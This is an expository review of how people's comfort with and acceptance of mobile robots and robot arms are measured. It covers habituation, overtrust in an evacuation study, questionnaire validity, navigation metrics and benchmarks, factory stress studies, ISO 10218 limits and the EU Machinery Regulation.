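People often let a robot come closer after meeting it a few times. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) describes an earlier study in which comfortable approach distances shrank over the first one or two sessions and then stayed roughly steady. Distances also fell with experience in the 2022 study by Leichtmann and colleagues. In Pacchierotti's study, all three passing distances scored higher the second time, though the score for the widest rose only from 4.2 to 4.3.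 The researchers thought it helped that the robot always started in the same place and turned right.

Jafari's participants did not get used to the robot over five encounters. The average rating was 3.84 in the first and 3.81 in the last. Ratings of the slower robot gradually fell and those of the faster one rose until both reached 3.81, but with 16 people in each group, neither trend was statistically significant. Five passes in one session may be too few for people to get used to a robot, or people who volunteer to meet one may feel little unease to begin with. Most of these volunteers were already familiar with mobile robots and trusted them more than the general public does.

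If the first one or two sessions matter most, a trial that lasts an afternoon will overstate the discomfort of a nurse who works beside a robot for a year. It will be about right for a hospital visitor, who may meet the robot only once. A company that tests its robot on its own staff will understate the visitor's discomfort, because the staff are already used to the robot.

Familiarity makes people more comfortable around a robot but doesn't change the robot. A robot moving at 0.6 metres per second takes about 1.7 seconds to cover a metre and 0.8 seconds to cover half a metre. Someone who has become comfortable standing half a metre away instead of a metre has half as long to get out of the way if the brakes fail. That is reasonable if the brakes are good, but people can also get used to a robot with bad brakes, as long as nothing has gone wrong yet.

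### Following a robot out of a fire

The best-known evidence that people can trust a robot too much comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot first guided each participant to a meeting room. It did this badly for half of them. According to Georgia Tech, where the team worked, it went into the wrong room and drove in circles before reaching the right one. Once the participant was in the meeting room with the door shut, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot, now lit up, was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the door they had used to enter the building, which had exit signs.

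All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. The team then tried worse failures in small exploratory studies. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

A result of 26 out of 26 is striking, though a sample of that size can't rule out that about one person in eight would refuse. It is less clear what the participants were trusting, because they knew they were in a university study and may have assumed that no researcher would let a robot lead them into danger. The smoke also gave them a reason to avoid the hallway, and the back exit was real, so following the robot in the main experiment was not a mistake. The dark room is better evidence of misplaced trust, but only a handful of people saw it. The experiment also didn't compare the robot with a person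 or a lit sign pointing the same way, and people might have followed those just as readily.

In the team's earlier computer simulations, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. The pressure of a convincing emergency may explain the difference, or the robot may have seemed authoritative because nothing else in the smoke was giving directions. Real evacuations usually involve other people. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that people in emergencies tend to form calm, orderly crowds and follow them, so they might follow the crowd instead of a robot.

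Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, reports that people still tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't. Wagner was on the original team, so this extends the earlier finding but does not independently replicate it. The evidence suggests that watching a robot fail does not reliably make people cautious about it minutes later, though it does not establish that everyone will follow any robot out of a burning building.

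### When more comfort is not an improvement

Comfort ratings are most useful for comparing two ways of doing the same job at the same risk. If a robot can pass at 0.3 or 0.4 metres without delaying anyone, and people prefer 0.4, it should pass at 0.4. Discomfort also matters when the fear behind it is mistaken. The two frightened people in Pacchierotti's corridor experiment were in little danger, but they had an unpleasant walk, and in a hospital they might have avoided that corridor afterwards.

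Comfort is poor evidence of actual safety. People can't see a worn brake or a software fault, and the evacuation participants did not act on a failure they had seen. A high comfort score therefore doesn't justify ending the search for hazards, though a low score is a reason to look for one, since the people complaining may have noticed something the engineers missed.

Whether greater comfort is an improvement depends on how designers achieve it. Slowing a robot down usually makes people more comfortable and lowers the risk. A rounder face or a warmer voice can make people more comfortable without changing the risk, but the risk rises if they then stand closer or stop watching the arm. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the robot, and argue that designers should aim for people to rely on a robot only as much as its trustworthiness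 warrants. For an unreliable robot, that can mean making people warier. Wagner drew a similar lesson from the fire experiment. In the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), he said that a more important question now might be how to prevent people from trusting such robots too much.

The visitor on crutches turned back because he correctly judged that he couldn't get out of the robot's way in time. If the robot had looked friendlier, he might have felt more comfortable and kept walking towards it, which would have made him more likely to fall.

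## How acceptability is measured, and how far the measures can be trusted

A hospital can ask people whether they find its delivery robot acceptable, or it can calculate a proxy metric, such as a distance in metres, from the robot's recorded movements. Asking takes time, and the answers depend on whom the hospital asks and what it shows them. Calculating a metric is quick and repeatable, but the metric is only useful if it rises and falls with people's judgements, so it has to be checked against what they report, like the bodily signals described earlier.

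### What the questionnaires ask

The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS), which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed in Japan, measures what people think of robots in general. People rate their agreement with 14 statements, such as "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot", from 1 to 5. Six statements are about dealing with robots, five about their influence on society, and three about robots and emotions. A hospital could use the scale to find out whether its night staff are warier of robots than its day staff, but not to compare two ways a robot might drive down a corridor, because the statements aren't about any particular robot.

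Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published the Godspeed questionnaires in 2009. People use them to rate a particular robot between pairs of opposite words, such as machinelike and humanlike, unfriendly and friendly, or incompetent and competent. The five scales cover how humanlike, alive, likeable, intelligent and safe the robot seems. On the safety scale, people rate their own state, with pairs such as anxious and relaxed.

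Colleen Carpinella and colleagues built the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) partly from the Godspeed questionnaire. People rate from 1 to 9 how closely they associate each of 18 words with the robot. Six words measure warmth (e.g. "compassionate"), six measure competence (e.g. "reliable") and six measure discomfort (e.g. "scary").

None of these questionnaires includes a question about whether the robot should have behaved as it did. The nurse who pressed herself against the wall could rate the robot as highly reliable and not at all scary, and still think it should keep to one side.

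Newer scales measure more aspects of acceptability. *Development and Validation of the Robot Acceptance Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2025) describes a set of 40 questions about a robot's usefulness, its identity, the feelings it evokes and its attractiveness. To test them, the researchers showed 208 Italians aged 14 to 90 a four-to-seven-second video in which the humanoid robot Pepper gave its name and offered to help with daily activities.

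The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire is meant for chatbots and virtual characters as well as robots. More than 120 researchers contributed to it, according to *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025). The questionnaire covers 19 topics, with 90 statements in the long version and 24 in the short one. People who interacted with the agent rate statements such as "I can rely on" the agent, while observers rate the same statements about "the user". A bystander could fill in the observer's version, but she would be judging somebody else's experience. This doesn't suit the visitor on crutches, because he met a robot with no user in sight and his own experience is the one that matters.

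### Consistent answers and correct answers

Researchers check what a questionnaire measures partly by factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer alike. If nearly everyone who calls a robot friendly also calls it kind, the two words probably measure the same thing. The Robot Acceptance Questionnaire was designed to cover four topics, but the answers fell into only two groups, which were named positive and negative attitude. This is perhaps to be expected, because people who have watched a few seconds of video may form a general liking or dislike but hardly separate opinions about a robot's usefulness and its identity.

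Godspeed has a similar problem. When Carpinella's team analysed answers to it, the questions fell into three groups, human likeness, intelligence and likeability, instead of five. Perceived safety did not form its own group, which is a problem for anyone who uses Godspeed to measure it. The NARS questions form three groups in some countries but two in the Portuguese and Polish versions, so comparing average scores between countries is risky.

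Reliability means that a questionnaire gives consistent results. Researchers usually report internal consistency, or how closely the answers to related questions agree. They calculate it as Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is the usual minimum. Both halves of the Robot Acceptance Questionnaire scored 0.93. But asking nearly the same question many times also raises alpha, so a high score doesn't show that the questions cover the subject. Test–retest reliability is harder to achieve because the same people have to give similar answers weeks later.

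A questionnaire is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Twenty questions about a robot's colour could be reliable, but they would not be a valid measure of acceptability. To establish validity, researchers check that the questions cover the topic, that people understand them, and that the scores relate to other measures as theory predicts.

In *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Vagnetti, Camp and colleagues (2024) searched 3,828 records and found 27 instruments for social and domestic robots that researchers had tried to validate. Godspeed was not among them because the review included only studies that set out to validate an instrument. Developers had examined internal consistency for 26 of the 27 instruments and the grouping of questions for 24, but they had tested reliability over time for only four. They had checked whether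 different groups of people interpret the questions in the same way for only one instrument, comparing boys and girls. No instrument had high-quality evidence overall for content validity, which is whether the questions cover the topic.

No study had measured measurement error, which is how much a score varies when nothing has really changed, or responsiveness, which is whether the score changes when the person's view does. Vagnetti and colleagues note that both matter most in medicine, where a doctor needs to know whether a patient has improved. They also matter a great deal for a robot in daily use. A hospital that surveys its nurses before a robot arrives and again six months later needs to know whether a change in scores reflects a change in the nurses' views.

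A rough calculation for the NARS shows how large the error can be. The standard formula for one person is:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − reliability)

The three parts of the NARS had test–retest reliabilities of 0.74, 0.71 and 0.54. At 0.74, the smallest detectable change in one person's score is 1.4 standard deviations (SD, the spread of scores between people). A nurse with an average attitude would have to become more negative than about 92% of her colleagues before the hospital could be confident that her attitude had changed. At 0.54, the smallest detectable change is 1.9 SD. Group averages are much steadier, and for 30 nurses the 1.4 SD falls to about 0.25 SD. The scale may therefore be precise enough to track a ward's average attitude, but it is too imprecise to track one nurse's.

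Fitrianie and colleagues deliberately did not test their questionnaire's responsiveness, meaning its ability to detect change over time, because they regard such change as a matter for each study's own outcome measures. That is reasonable for comparing chatbots in a single session, but it means the questionnaire, though developed with unusual care, has not been shown to detect people getting used to an agent or tiring of it.

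### Measuring the robot's path

Researchers who study robots moving among people can also work from recorded positions. The simplest proxy metric is the closest distance between the robot and a person. Another is the time spent inside personal space:

intrusion = time closer than the threshold ÷ total time

Researchers measure smoothness by adding up how much the robot turns, or by calculating jerk, which is how quickly its acceleration changes. A more elaborate measure, called social work, is based on the social force model that Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995. In that model, pedestrians move as if their goals pulled them and other people and walls pushed them away. Social work is the total strength of these imaginary pushes on the robot and of the pushes it exerts on the people around it.

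None of these metrics shows who gave way. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (Wenzel and Probst, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulation in which a robot and a person start 20 metres apart and move towards each other. They passed at 1.18 metres whether the person or the robot did all the avoiding, and every other measure based on distance or predicted collision was also identical. The robot scored better on smoothness when it didn't give way, because it never had to adjust its path.

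They proposed two new metrics. Conflict intensity measures how long and how directly two parties are on course to collide. It starts from the distance at which they would pass if both kept their present speed and direction:

passing distance = |r × v| ÷ |v|

Here r is the position of one party relative to the other, and v is their relative velocity. The conflict potential is 1 for a head-on course and falls to 0 when the two would just clear each other:

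conflict potential = max(0, 1 − passing distance ÷ (s₁ + s₂))

The radii s₁ and s₂ describe the size of each party and can include some personal space. Conflict intensity is the conflict potential added up over time.

Responsibility divides the credit for resolving the conflict. At each moment, the researcher compares the actual conflict potential with what it would have been if one party had kept its previous velocity. The sum of these reductions, divided by the conflict potential at the start, is that party's share. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would make the shares negative.)

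Suppose the nurse and the delivery robot are 6 metres apart and heading straight for each other. She walks at 1 metre per second, the robot drives at 0.5, and each has a radius of half a metre. The passing distance is 0, so the conflict potential is 1. After one second they are 4.5 metres apart, and she begins to drift sideways at 0.34 metres per second. The passing distance becomes 4.5 × 0.34 ÷ 1.54, or about 1 metre, and the conflict potential drops to 0. The potential was 1 for one second, so the conflict intensity is 1.0, and all the responsibility is hers.

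| What happens | Closest distance | Conflict intensity | Robot's share | Nurse's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse moves aside after 1 second | 1 m | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot moves aside after 1 second | 1 m | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot does half after 1 second, nurse the rest after 2 | 1 m | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nurse moves aside after 3 seconds | 1 m | 3.0 | 0 | 1 |

The closest distance is the same in all four cases. An engineer who looked only at that distance would not notice that, in the last case, the nurse has only 1.5 metres left and has to leap sideways at 1.3 metres per second.

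The responsibility measure still doesn't account for who was able to move. An even split of responsibility may be fair between two healthy adults, but not between a robot and a man on crutches. The passing-distance formula also doesn't check whether the closest approach is still to come. If the man walked directly away from the robot, the formula would count a full conflict even as the gap grew. One extra rule could fix this.

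Wenzel and Probst tested their metrics only on simulated pairs and did not compare them with people's opinions. The hallway experiments described earlier are somewhat encouraging, because the robots that did more of the avoiding were generally rated as more competent. But those robots also differed in how clearly they signalled which side they would pass on.

### What benchmark rules leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that lets researchers compare robots, and its designers have to decide what counts as too close and which runs to include. Three papers from 2026 made different choices:

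- Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SONG*, tested robots that navigate by camera in a realistic simulation.
- Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, trained simulated robots to keep their distance in crowds.
- Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, tested a real robot among real people in a laboratory in Turin.

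| Benchmark | What counts as close | Runs scored for social behaviour | What can be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Under 0.5 m | All | A collision at the end of a clear run |
| Soualhi and colleagues | Up to 0.25 m and up to 0.45 m | Only those that reached the goal | Every run with a collision |
| Trepella and colleagues | Hall's four zones | All | A robot that keeps its distance by standing still |

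In the easiest set of tests by Huang and colleagues, a navigation program called NavDP hit a pedestrian in 47.5% of runs. Yet it scored 96.86% for respecting personal space, while human operators, who hit someone in only 2.5% of runs, scored 90.82%. This is probably because the score is the share of time spent outside people's personal space. At top speed, a robot and a pedestrian cover the last half-metre between them in a third of a second, so a ten-second run that ends in a head-on collision can still score about 97%. The human operators apparently scored lower because they spent more time close to people.

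The pedestrians in that simulation follow fixed paths and never react to the robot. This exposes a robot that relies on everyone else to step aside, which a test with real people can easily miss. But for the same reason, the benchmark can't measure how much people would have to adjust to the robot.

Soualhi and colleagues left failed runs out of their social scores because a collision cuts a run short and distorts the averages. They report collisions separately, but someone who read only the social scores could choose the wrong robot. In the corridor tests, one robot trained without any social reward spent 10.9% of its time within 0.45 metres of people. Adding a reward based on relative speed cut this to 6.6%, but the share of runs that ended in a collision rose from 27% to 37%, and the 6.6% excludes those runs.

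They also trained their own best robot with a reward for staying out of people's personal zones, then scored it partly on how well it did so. It scored well on this and had fewer collisions than the robot with no social reward. They did not test whether people would prefer it, and leave that question to a future study.

Their intimate and personal zones end at 0.25 and 0.45 metres, whereas Hall's end at 0.45 and 1.2, so fewer approaches count as intrusions under their limits. A robot that passes everybody at half a metre would spend no time in their personal zone but a good deal of time in Hall's. Percentages from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even when they have the same label.

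### Whether the metrics match people's judgements

*Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of proxy metrics so far. The researchers drove a small wheeled robot among people in eight situations, including a corridor, several kinds of crossing and a blind turn, three times each. Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France watched overhead animations made from recordings of the runs and rated the robot from 1 to 5 on unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and how well it anticipated collisions. The researchers calculated 11 metrics from the same 24 runs.

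First they used a computer to sort the runs into two groups by their ratings, and then again by their metrics. They compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. With all 11 metrics, the index was −0.04. For groups of roughly equal size, this means the two groupings matched on only 12 or 13 of the 24 runs, about as many as expected by chance.

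They then tried all 2,047 possible combinations of metrics. The best used average speed, social work per second, closeness to people and time in the intimate and personal zones. It reached 0.54, which corresponds to about 21 of the 24 runs. Random groupings would match this well about once in 3,600 attempts. If the 2,047 combinations were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one would match this well by luck. The combinations overlap heavily, so the true chance is lower, but the result needs testing on new runs before anyone uses these metrics in place of a survey.

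Trepella and colleagues also looked for links between individual metrics and ratings, and kept those with a correlation above 0.4. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation. Distance to people and time in their personal zones were linked to unobtrusiveness, friendliness and anticipation. Average speed was linked only to anticipation. Smoothness was linked only to the time taken to reach the goal, although the team had expected it to be linked to the total amount of turning. Social work, which they considered the most complete of the social metrics, was not clearly linked to any rating. With 44 pairs, about two would pass a significance test at the usual 5% level by chance.

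Part of the mismatch may come from how the team scaled the metrics. In each situation, they gave the best of the three runs a score of 1 even if all three were bad, whereas human raters could give all three low marks.

People also judged some runs harshly because the robot behaved badly for part of the way. An average over the whole run hides this, because twenty seconds of good driving offset two seconds of cutting somebody off. A nurse who had to flatten herself against the wall would probably still judge the run badly.

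RESONATE was a much larger experiment by mostly the same team, with the same model of robot and similar situations. The team ran each of eight control programs five times in each of eight situations, for 320 runs. This time the 30 people who rated the robot had walked around it themselves, and they did not know which program it was using. The paper gives two situations as examples of a strong correlation between the distance the robot kept and how safe people said it was. But people rated safety in seven situations, and the published averages for the eight programs are enough to calculate the correlation in each.

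| Situation | Correlation between distance and rated safety |
|---|---|
| Two people cross from the same side | 0.88 |
| Robot meets one person in a corridor | 0.67 |
| Robot overtakes one person | 0.58 |
| Three people cross | 0.57 |
| Robot takes a narrow turn | 0.49 |
| Robot crosses a room with three people | 0.07 |
| Two people cross from opposite sides | −0.55 |

The first two rows are the examples in the paper, and they show the strongest correlations. In the last row the relationship is reversed. The program that kept the greatest distance, 0.94 metres on average, got the lowest safety rating, 1.9 out of 5. The one that came closest, at 0.64 metres, got 3.7. With only eight programs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so only the 0.88 is significant, and the negative result could easily be chance. Still, distance was one of the best metrics in the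 earlier study, and here it would have been a poor guide in at least two of the seven situations.

The ratings are also uncertain. In the corridor, each program's average is based on five ratings. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the team found a significant difference in only one of the 39 sets of ratings they tested, for how natural the robot's movement looked in the narrow turn. A proxy metric can't agree closely with ratings that are mostly noise. With only five runs per program, RESONATE therefore can't show whether the metrics are wrong.

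### Who gives the ratings, and what they see

More ratings will not help if they come from the wrong people. In one hospital study, physicians watched videos of a robot and rated its acceptability at about 82% in every scenario. The robot may have been equally acceptable in all of them, the physicians may have been expressing a general approval of hospital robots, or the scenarios may have differed in ways that matter only to someone who has to get out of the robot's way. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. It would help to include a scenario in which the robot plainly misbehaves, such as trapping a nurse in the corner of a lift. If that also scored 82%, the method would not be measuring the robot's behaviour.

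No participant in that study had to press against a wall. Physicians can reasonably judge whether a robot would disrupt their own work, but they are not well placed to judge how it would affect porters, patients or visitors. A hospital's board might read 82% in a report as strong support without asking whose support it was.

Video shows everyone exactly the same behaviour, lets researchers recruit hundreds of people cheaply, and puts no one at risk if the robot misbehaves. But it leaves out much of what makes a robot hard to live with. A person watching from above can't hear the motor or feel that the robot is coming straight at her. In the animations for *Metrics vs Surveys*, the raters saw little more than moving positions, which is the same information the metrics use. This should have made it easier for the ratings and the metrics to agree, so the weak results are even more discouraging.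 Agreement could be worse with people in the same room as the robot.

Live trials have their own distortions. Each RESONATE participant wore a U-shaped tracking frame around the neck, about 30 centimetres across, and knew that the robot was being studied. One role was to block the robot's path deliberately. Participants gave their ratings at the end, so their memories of one run may have affected how they rated another.

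Novelty affects both methods, and as with comfort, a single session is better evidence about a hospital visitor than about a nurse who will work beside the robot for months. To track the nurse's views over time, researchers would need repeated surveys with an instrument known to detect change, and none of the 27 instruments in the review had been shown to do that.

The samples are narrow as well. The RESONATE participants were Italian volunteers aged 20 to 40, three-quarters of them men, and most were somewhat familiar with robots. The people who rated the animations were more varied, but none was over 60. If older people or people who walk slowly need more room, neither study could have detected it. Robots that used a metric tuned to match these ratings would follow the preferences of young, mobile adults.

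Few findings in this field have been replicated, and the variety of questionnaires is one reason. Fitrianie and colleagues surveyed six years of a conference on virtual agents and found 81 studies that used 89 different questionnaires, of which 76% appeared in only one paper. When two teams use different questionnaires and get different results, it is hard to know whether the robots differed or only the questions. A shared questionnaire and shared recordings would help. The RESONATE team has published its trajectories and ratings, so other researchers can now check whether the best combination from *Metrics vs Surveys* works on runs that were not used to choose it.

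### Reporting a profile instead of one score

Researchers proposed in 2026 that studies should report a profile of several measures instead of a single acceptability score. The results in Turin support this. When Trepella and colleagues averaged all 11 metrics into one number, the three runs of each situation became hard to tell apart, although the survey showed clear differences. A run that was good on one metric and bad on another scored about the same as a run that was mediocre on both.

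In RESONATE's narrow turn, the robot had to turn into a passage while a person was coming out of it. Results from four of the eight programs are enough to show what a profile can reveal. Two use DWA, an older planner that scores possible speeds for the next moment, and two use MPPI, which compares many possible paths. One version of each also tries to keep social work low.

| Program | Reached the goal | Distance kept | Safety | Friendliness | Naturalness |
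|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 5 of 5 runs | 0.36 m | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| DWA with social work | 1 of 5 | 0.83 m | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| MPPI | 3 of 5 | 0.50 m | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| MPPI with social work | 5 of 5 | 0.52 m | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

DWA with social work ranks best by distance, but it failed four times out of five because it stopped in the middle of the corner when the person appeared. Every rater gave its movement the lowest possible mark for naturalness. Plain MPPI has the best safety ratings but failed twice. Plain DWA always arrived but got the lowest safety rating of the four. MPPI with social work is at or near the top on every measure except distance, so a hospital could choose it without deciding how to weigh friendliness ratings against failed deliveries.

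A profile won't always show such a clear winner. It also lets a manufacturer advertise the 0.83 metres and leave out the other numbers. Researchers can limit this by choosing the measures before the trial and publishing all the results, including the collisions. A useful profile would also show how much people, rather than the robot, had to move out of the way, and give separate ratings for users, co-workers and bystanders. An average over all three groups could be high even if every bystander had turned back.

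## Factories and operating theatres

An assembly worker can't leave her bench every time a robot arm swings past, and a scrub nurse can't walk out of an operation, whereas the visitor on crutches could turn back when the robot came towards him. The worker and the nurse are trained and know what the machine is for, so they can judge it better than a passer-by. But they also need the job, so staying at their posts is weak evidence that they find the robot acceptable.

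### Strain beside a moving arm

In cell production, one worker assembles a whole product at a single bench, and in some factories a robot arm brings the parts. Kato and Arai, in *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators*, used bodily signals to assess mental stress in people working in such a cell. Operators showed more emotional stress when the arm approached faster or came closer. Adding voice guidance and an optical pointer to the written assembly instructions also raised both emotional and cognitive stress.

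In *Assessment of Operator Stress Induced by Robot Collaboration in Assembly*, Arai, Kato and Fujita (2010) measured the strain on operators by recording the electrical response of their skin while a robot arm moved at different speeds and distances. They recommended that the arm stay at least 2 metres away and move no faster than 0.5 metres per second. Telling operators about a movement beforehand also reduced the strain.

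The 2-metre recommendation suits the arm's travel between jobs better than the handover, because an arm can't hand anybody a part from that far away. It is also much more cautious than the half-metre at which comfort levelled off among Jafari's pedestrians, but an assembler has to look at her hands and can't watch the robot as a pedestrian can. Some of the skin response may also have been interest rather than distress.

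The warning helped and the spoken guidance did not, perhaps because operators needed to know what the arm was about to do but didn't need to hear instructions they could already read. The experiments differed in other ways too, so they don't establish this explanation, but a designer shouldn't assume that more communication always reduces stress.

### An arm that plans around the worker

A robot arm that moves more slowly and keeps farther from people usually gets less done. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah tested whether an arm could be easier to work beside without getting less done. Twenty people placed screws on a table while an arm moved among the same positions, as if brushing on sealant. Each person worked with two versions of the robot. The standard version took the shortest path to its next position.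 The human-aware version predicted where the person would reach next and planned a path around that area.

With the human-aware robot, people finished the task 5.57% faster. The person and the robot spent 19.9% more time moving simultaneously, and the average gap between them was 15.1% wider. The robot's idle time fell by 17.3% and the person's by 2.96%. People also said they felt safer, more comfortable and more satisfied with the robot as a teammate.

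A saving of 5.57% is modest, about three minutes in an hour, but it means the extra comfort did not slow this task. The saving probably comes from the fall in the robot's idle time, since a robot that has already planned to be elsewhere has less need to stop and wait for a person's hand to move.

Stratton and colleagues found no such gain in comfort when their mobile robot predicted people's movements more accurately. The workbench may be an easier case because a hand can go to only a few places next, and the order of work often reveals which one. Workers who skip steps or help a neighbour would be harder to predict, and a laboratory task with a fixed routine can't show how much of the benefit would remain when they do.

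Planning around people can also make a robot harder to predict. Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that a worker may feel anxious when an arm changes its path and approaches, because she doesn't know the new plan. They gave workers wearable devices that signal the arm's planned path by vibration. In a test where 16 people had to work out where the arm was heading, the devices cut task completion time by more than 45%. Unlike exaggerated motion, vibration still works when a worker is looking at her hands. But it helps only the people wearing the devices, so a cleaner crossing the cell without one would get no warning.

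### Whole shifts and fears about jobs

A robot arm may take over the heavy lifting and still be tiring to work beside. Bussolan, Baraldo and colleagues therefore ask about the net effect in *Assessing the Impact of Human-Robot Collaboration on Stress Levels and Cognitive Load*, using several bodily signals to assess stress during an industrial assembly task. *Exploring the impact of human-robot interaction on workers' mental stress* (2024) combines bodily signals with a workload questionnaire and examines the robot's presence, the complexity of the interaction and how people communicate with the robot.

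Most such experiments are much shorter than a working day. Gervasi, Capponi and colleagues (2023) developed a way to track stress, mental workload and fatigue over shifts of repetitive assembly, using sensors that don't interrupt the work. Measuring over a shift matters because four hundred handovers may wear a person out even if a single one causes no measurable strain. Employers should be careful with these sensors, because knowing that a manager can see their stress levels gives workers another reason to be stressed.

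Researchers also have trouble finding the right people to ask. Pinto, Lemos and colleagues (2025), in *Translation, Adaptation, and Validation in Portuguese of an Acceptance Scale*, adapted a questionnaire about humanoid robots to ask about collaborative robot arms in industry. They recruited through their own contacts, and about seven in ten participants had no experience with robots. The results therefore mostly describe what people imagine working with an arm is like.

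The questionnaire separates several kinds of objection. Answers fell into four groups: general anxiety about the robots, apprehension about their use in industry, trust in their developers, and expectations of social change. Moving the arm along a smoother path might reduce the anxiety, but it would not reassure a worker who thinks the company bought the arm to replace her.

Humanoid robots increase that worry because companies often promote them as able to do a person's job without any change to the factory. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea warned that no humanoid could enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management. As with Carolyn Marvin's protest in Philadelphia, the objection has little to do with how the robot moves, and working smoothly beside people if anything makes a humanoid a more convincing replacement for them.

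A company can respond to such fears with guarantees about jobs, retraining or a share of the gains. Pinto and colleagues cite earlier findings that workers' acceptance of robots depends on their involvement in introducing them. But involving workers achieves little if management has already decided on the redundancies.

### Limits on force and distance

For physical safety, manufacturers have detailed rules. ISO (2025), the international standards body, has published a new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the layout of the cell. The new edition absorbs ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists three types of collaboration in it:

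- In hand-guided control, a person leads the robot by hand.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops so that it never gets too close to a moving person.
- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but not hard enough to injure them.

For the second type, the engineer calculates a minimum separation. In ISO/TS 15066 the formula is essentially:

separation = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + allowances

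The reaction time is how long the robot's safety system takes to respond. The allowances cover sensor errors and the chance that someone reaches past the edge of the monitored area. If nobody measures the person's speed, the engineer assumes 1.6 metres per second.

Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then takes 0.2 seconds and 5 centimetres to stop. Before allowances, the required separation is 1.6 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05, or 0.58 metres. Arai's team recommended the same speed as a maximum, but a distance more than three times as long. An arm can therefore meet the separation rule at a distance where operators may well show strain, because the formula accounts for how fast a person can reach the arm and how fast the arm can stop, but not for how the person feels about it.

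For power and force limiting, ISO/TS 15066 sets force limits for different parts of the body. If the robot clamps a person against something, the limit is 140 newtons on the chest or hand, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons on the face. The specification also limits pressure, since the same force does more damage through a narrow edge. The pressure limits draw on an experiment in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find the pressure at which pain began.

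So even this physical limit depends partly on people's reports of what they felt. Engineers can use it as a number because researchers collected those reports in advance and because the onset of pain is fairly specific. No comparable table exists for psychological strain, and building one would be harder because strain depends on the task, the warning and the worker's experience, as well as on speed and distance.

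Part 2 also has clauses on status indicators and warning devices. A lamp may show a worker that the arm is live but not where it will move next.

According to ISO's description of its scope, Part 1 of the standard does not apply to medical or healthcare robots, or to service robots in places open to the public, so it does not cover many of the people in the earlier examples. A hospital delivery robot and a surgical robot therefore need other standards.

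### What the Machinery Regulation adds

European law covers some of the psychological effects that the force and distance limits leave out. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It keeps the directive's requirement that manufacturers reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and psychological stress as far as possible, and adds two relevant provisions.

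The first applies to machines whose behaviour can evolve and that work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or body movement. It must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, including "what it is going to do and why". This is close to a legal requirement for legibility, though a manufacturer can meet it with a screen or a voice as well as with motion. An ordinary robot arm that repeats a fixed program does not appear to be covered.

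The second is in the rules on moving parts. Manufacturers have to prevent dangerous contact, and psychological stress from interacting with the machine, in ways that suit how people and machines share the space. The regulation includes "human-machine coexistence in a shared space without direct collaboration", so the rules also cover a worker at the next bench who never touches the arm.

But she gets less protection than the operator, whom the regulation defines as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. The requirement for the arm to explain its planned actions covers only operators, so it does not apply to her. The provision on stress also seems not to cover fear of redundancy, because that fear comes from the employer's plans and not from interaction with the machine.

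The European Union has amended the regulation since 2023 without changing these provisions or the date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package to simplify AI law, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The European Commission must add these requirements to the regulation's annex on health and safety, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) describes a further amendment that negotiators agreed on in June 2026. It mainly concerns digital documents and fallback specifications where standards are missing.

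### How a manufacturer could show compliance

A manufacturer usually shows compliance by following a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has formally listed for this purpose. Authorities then presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of the new ISO 10218 to the list on 7 September 2026, but that list belongs to the old directive and expires on 20 January 2027.

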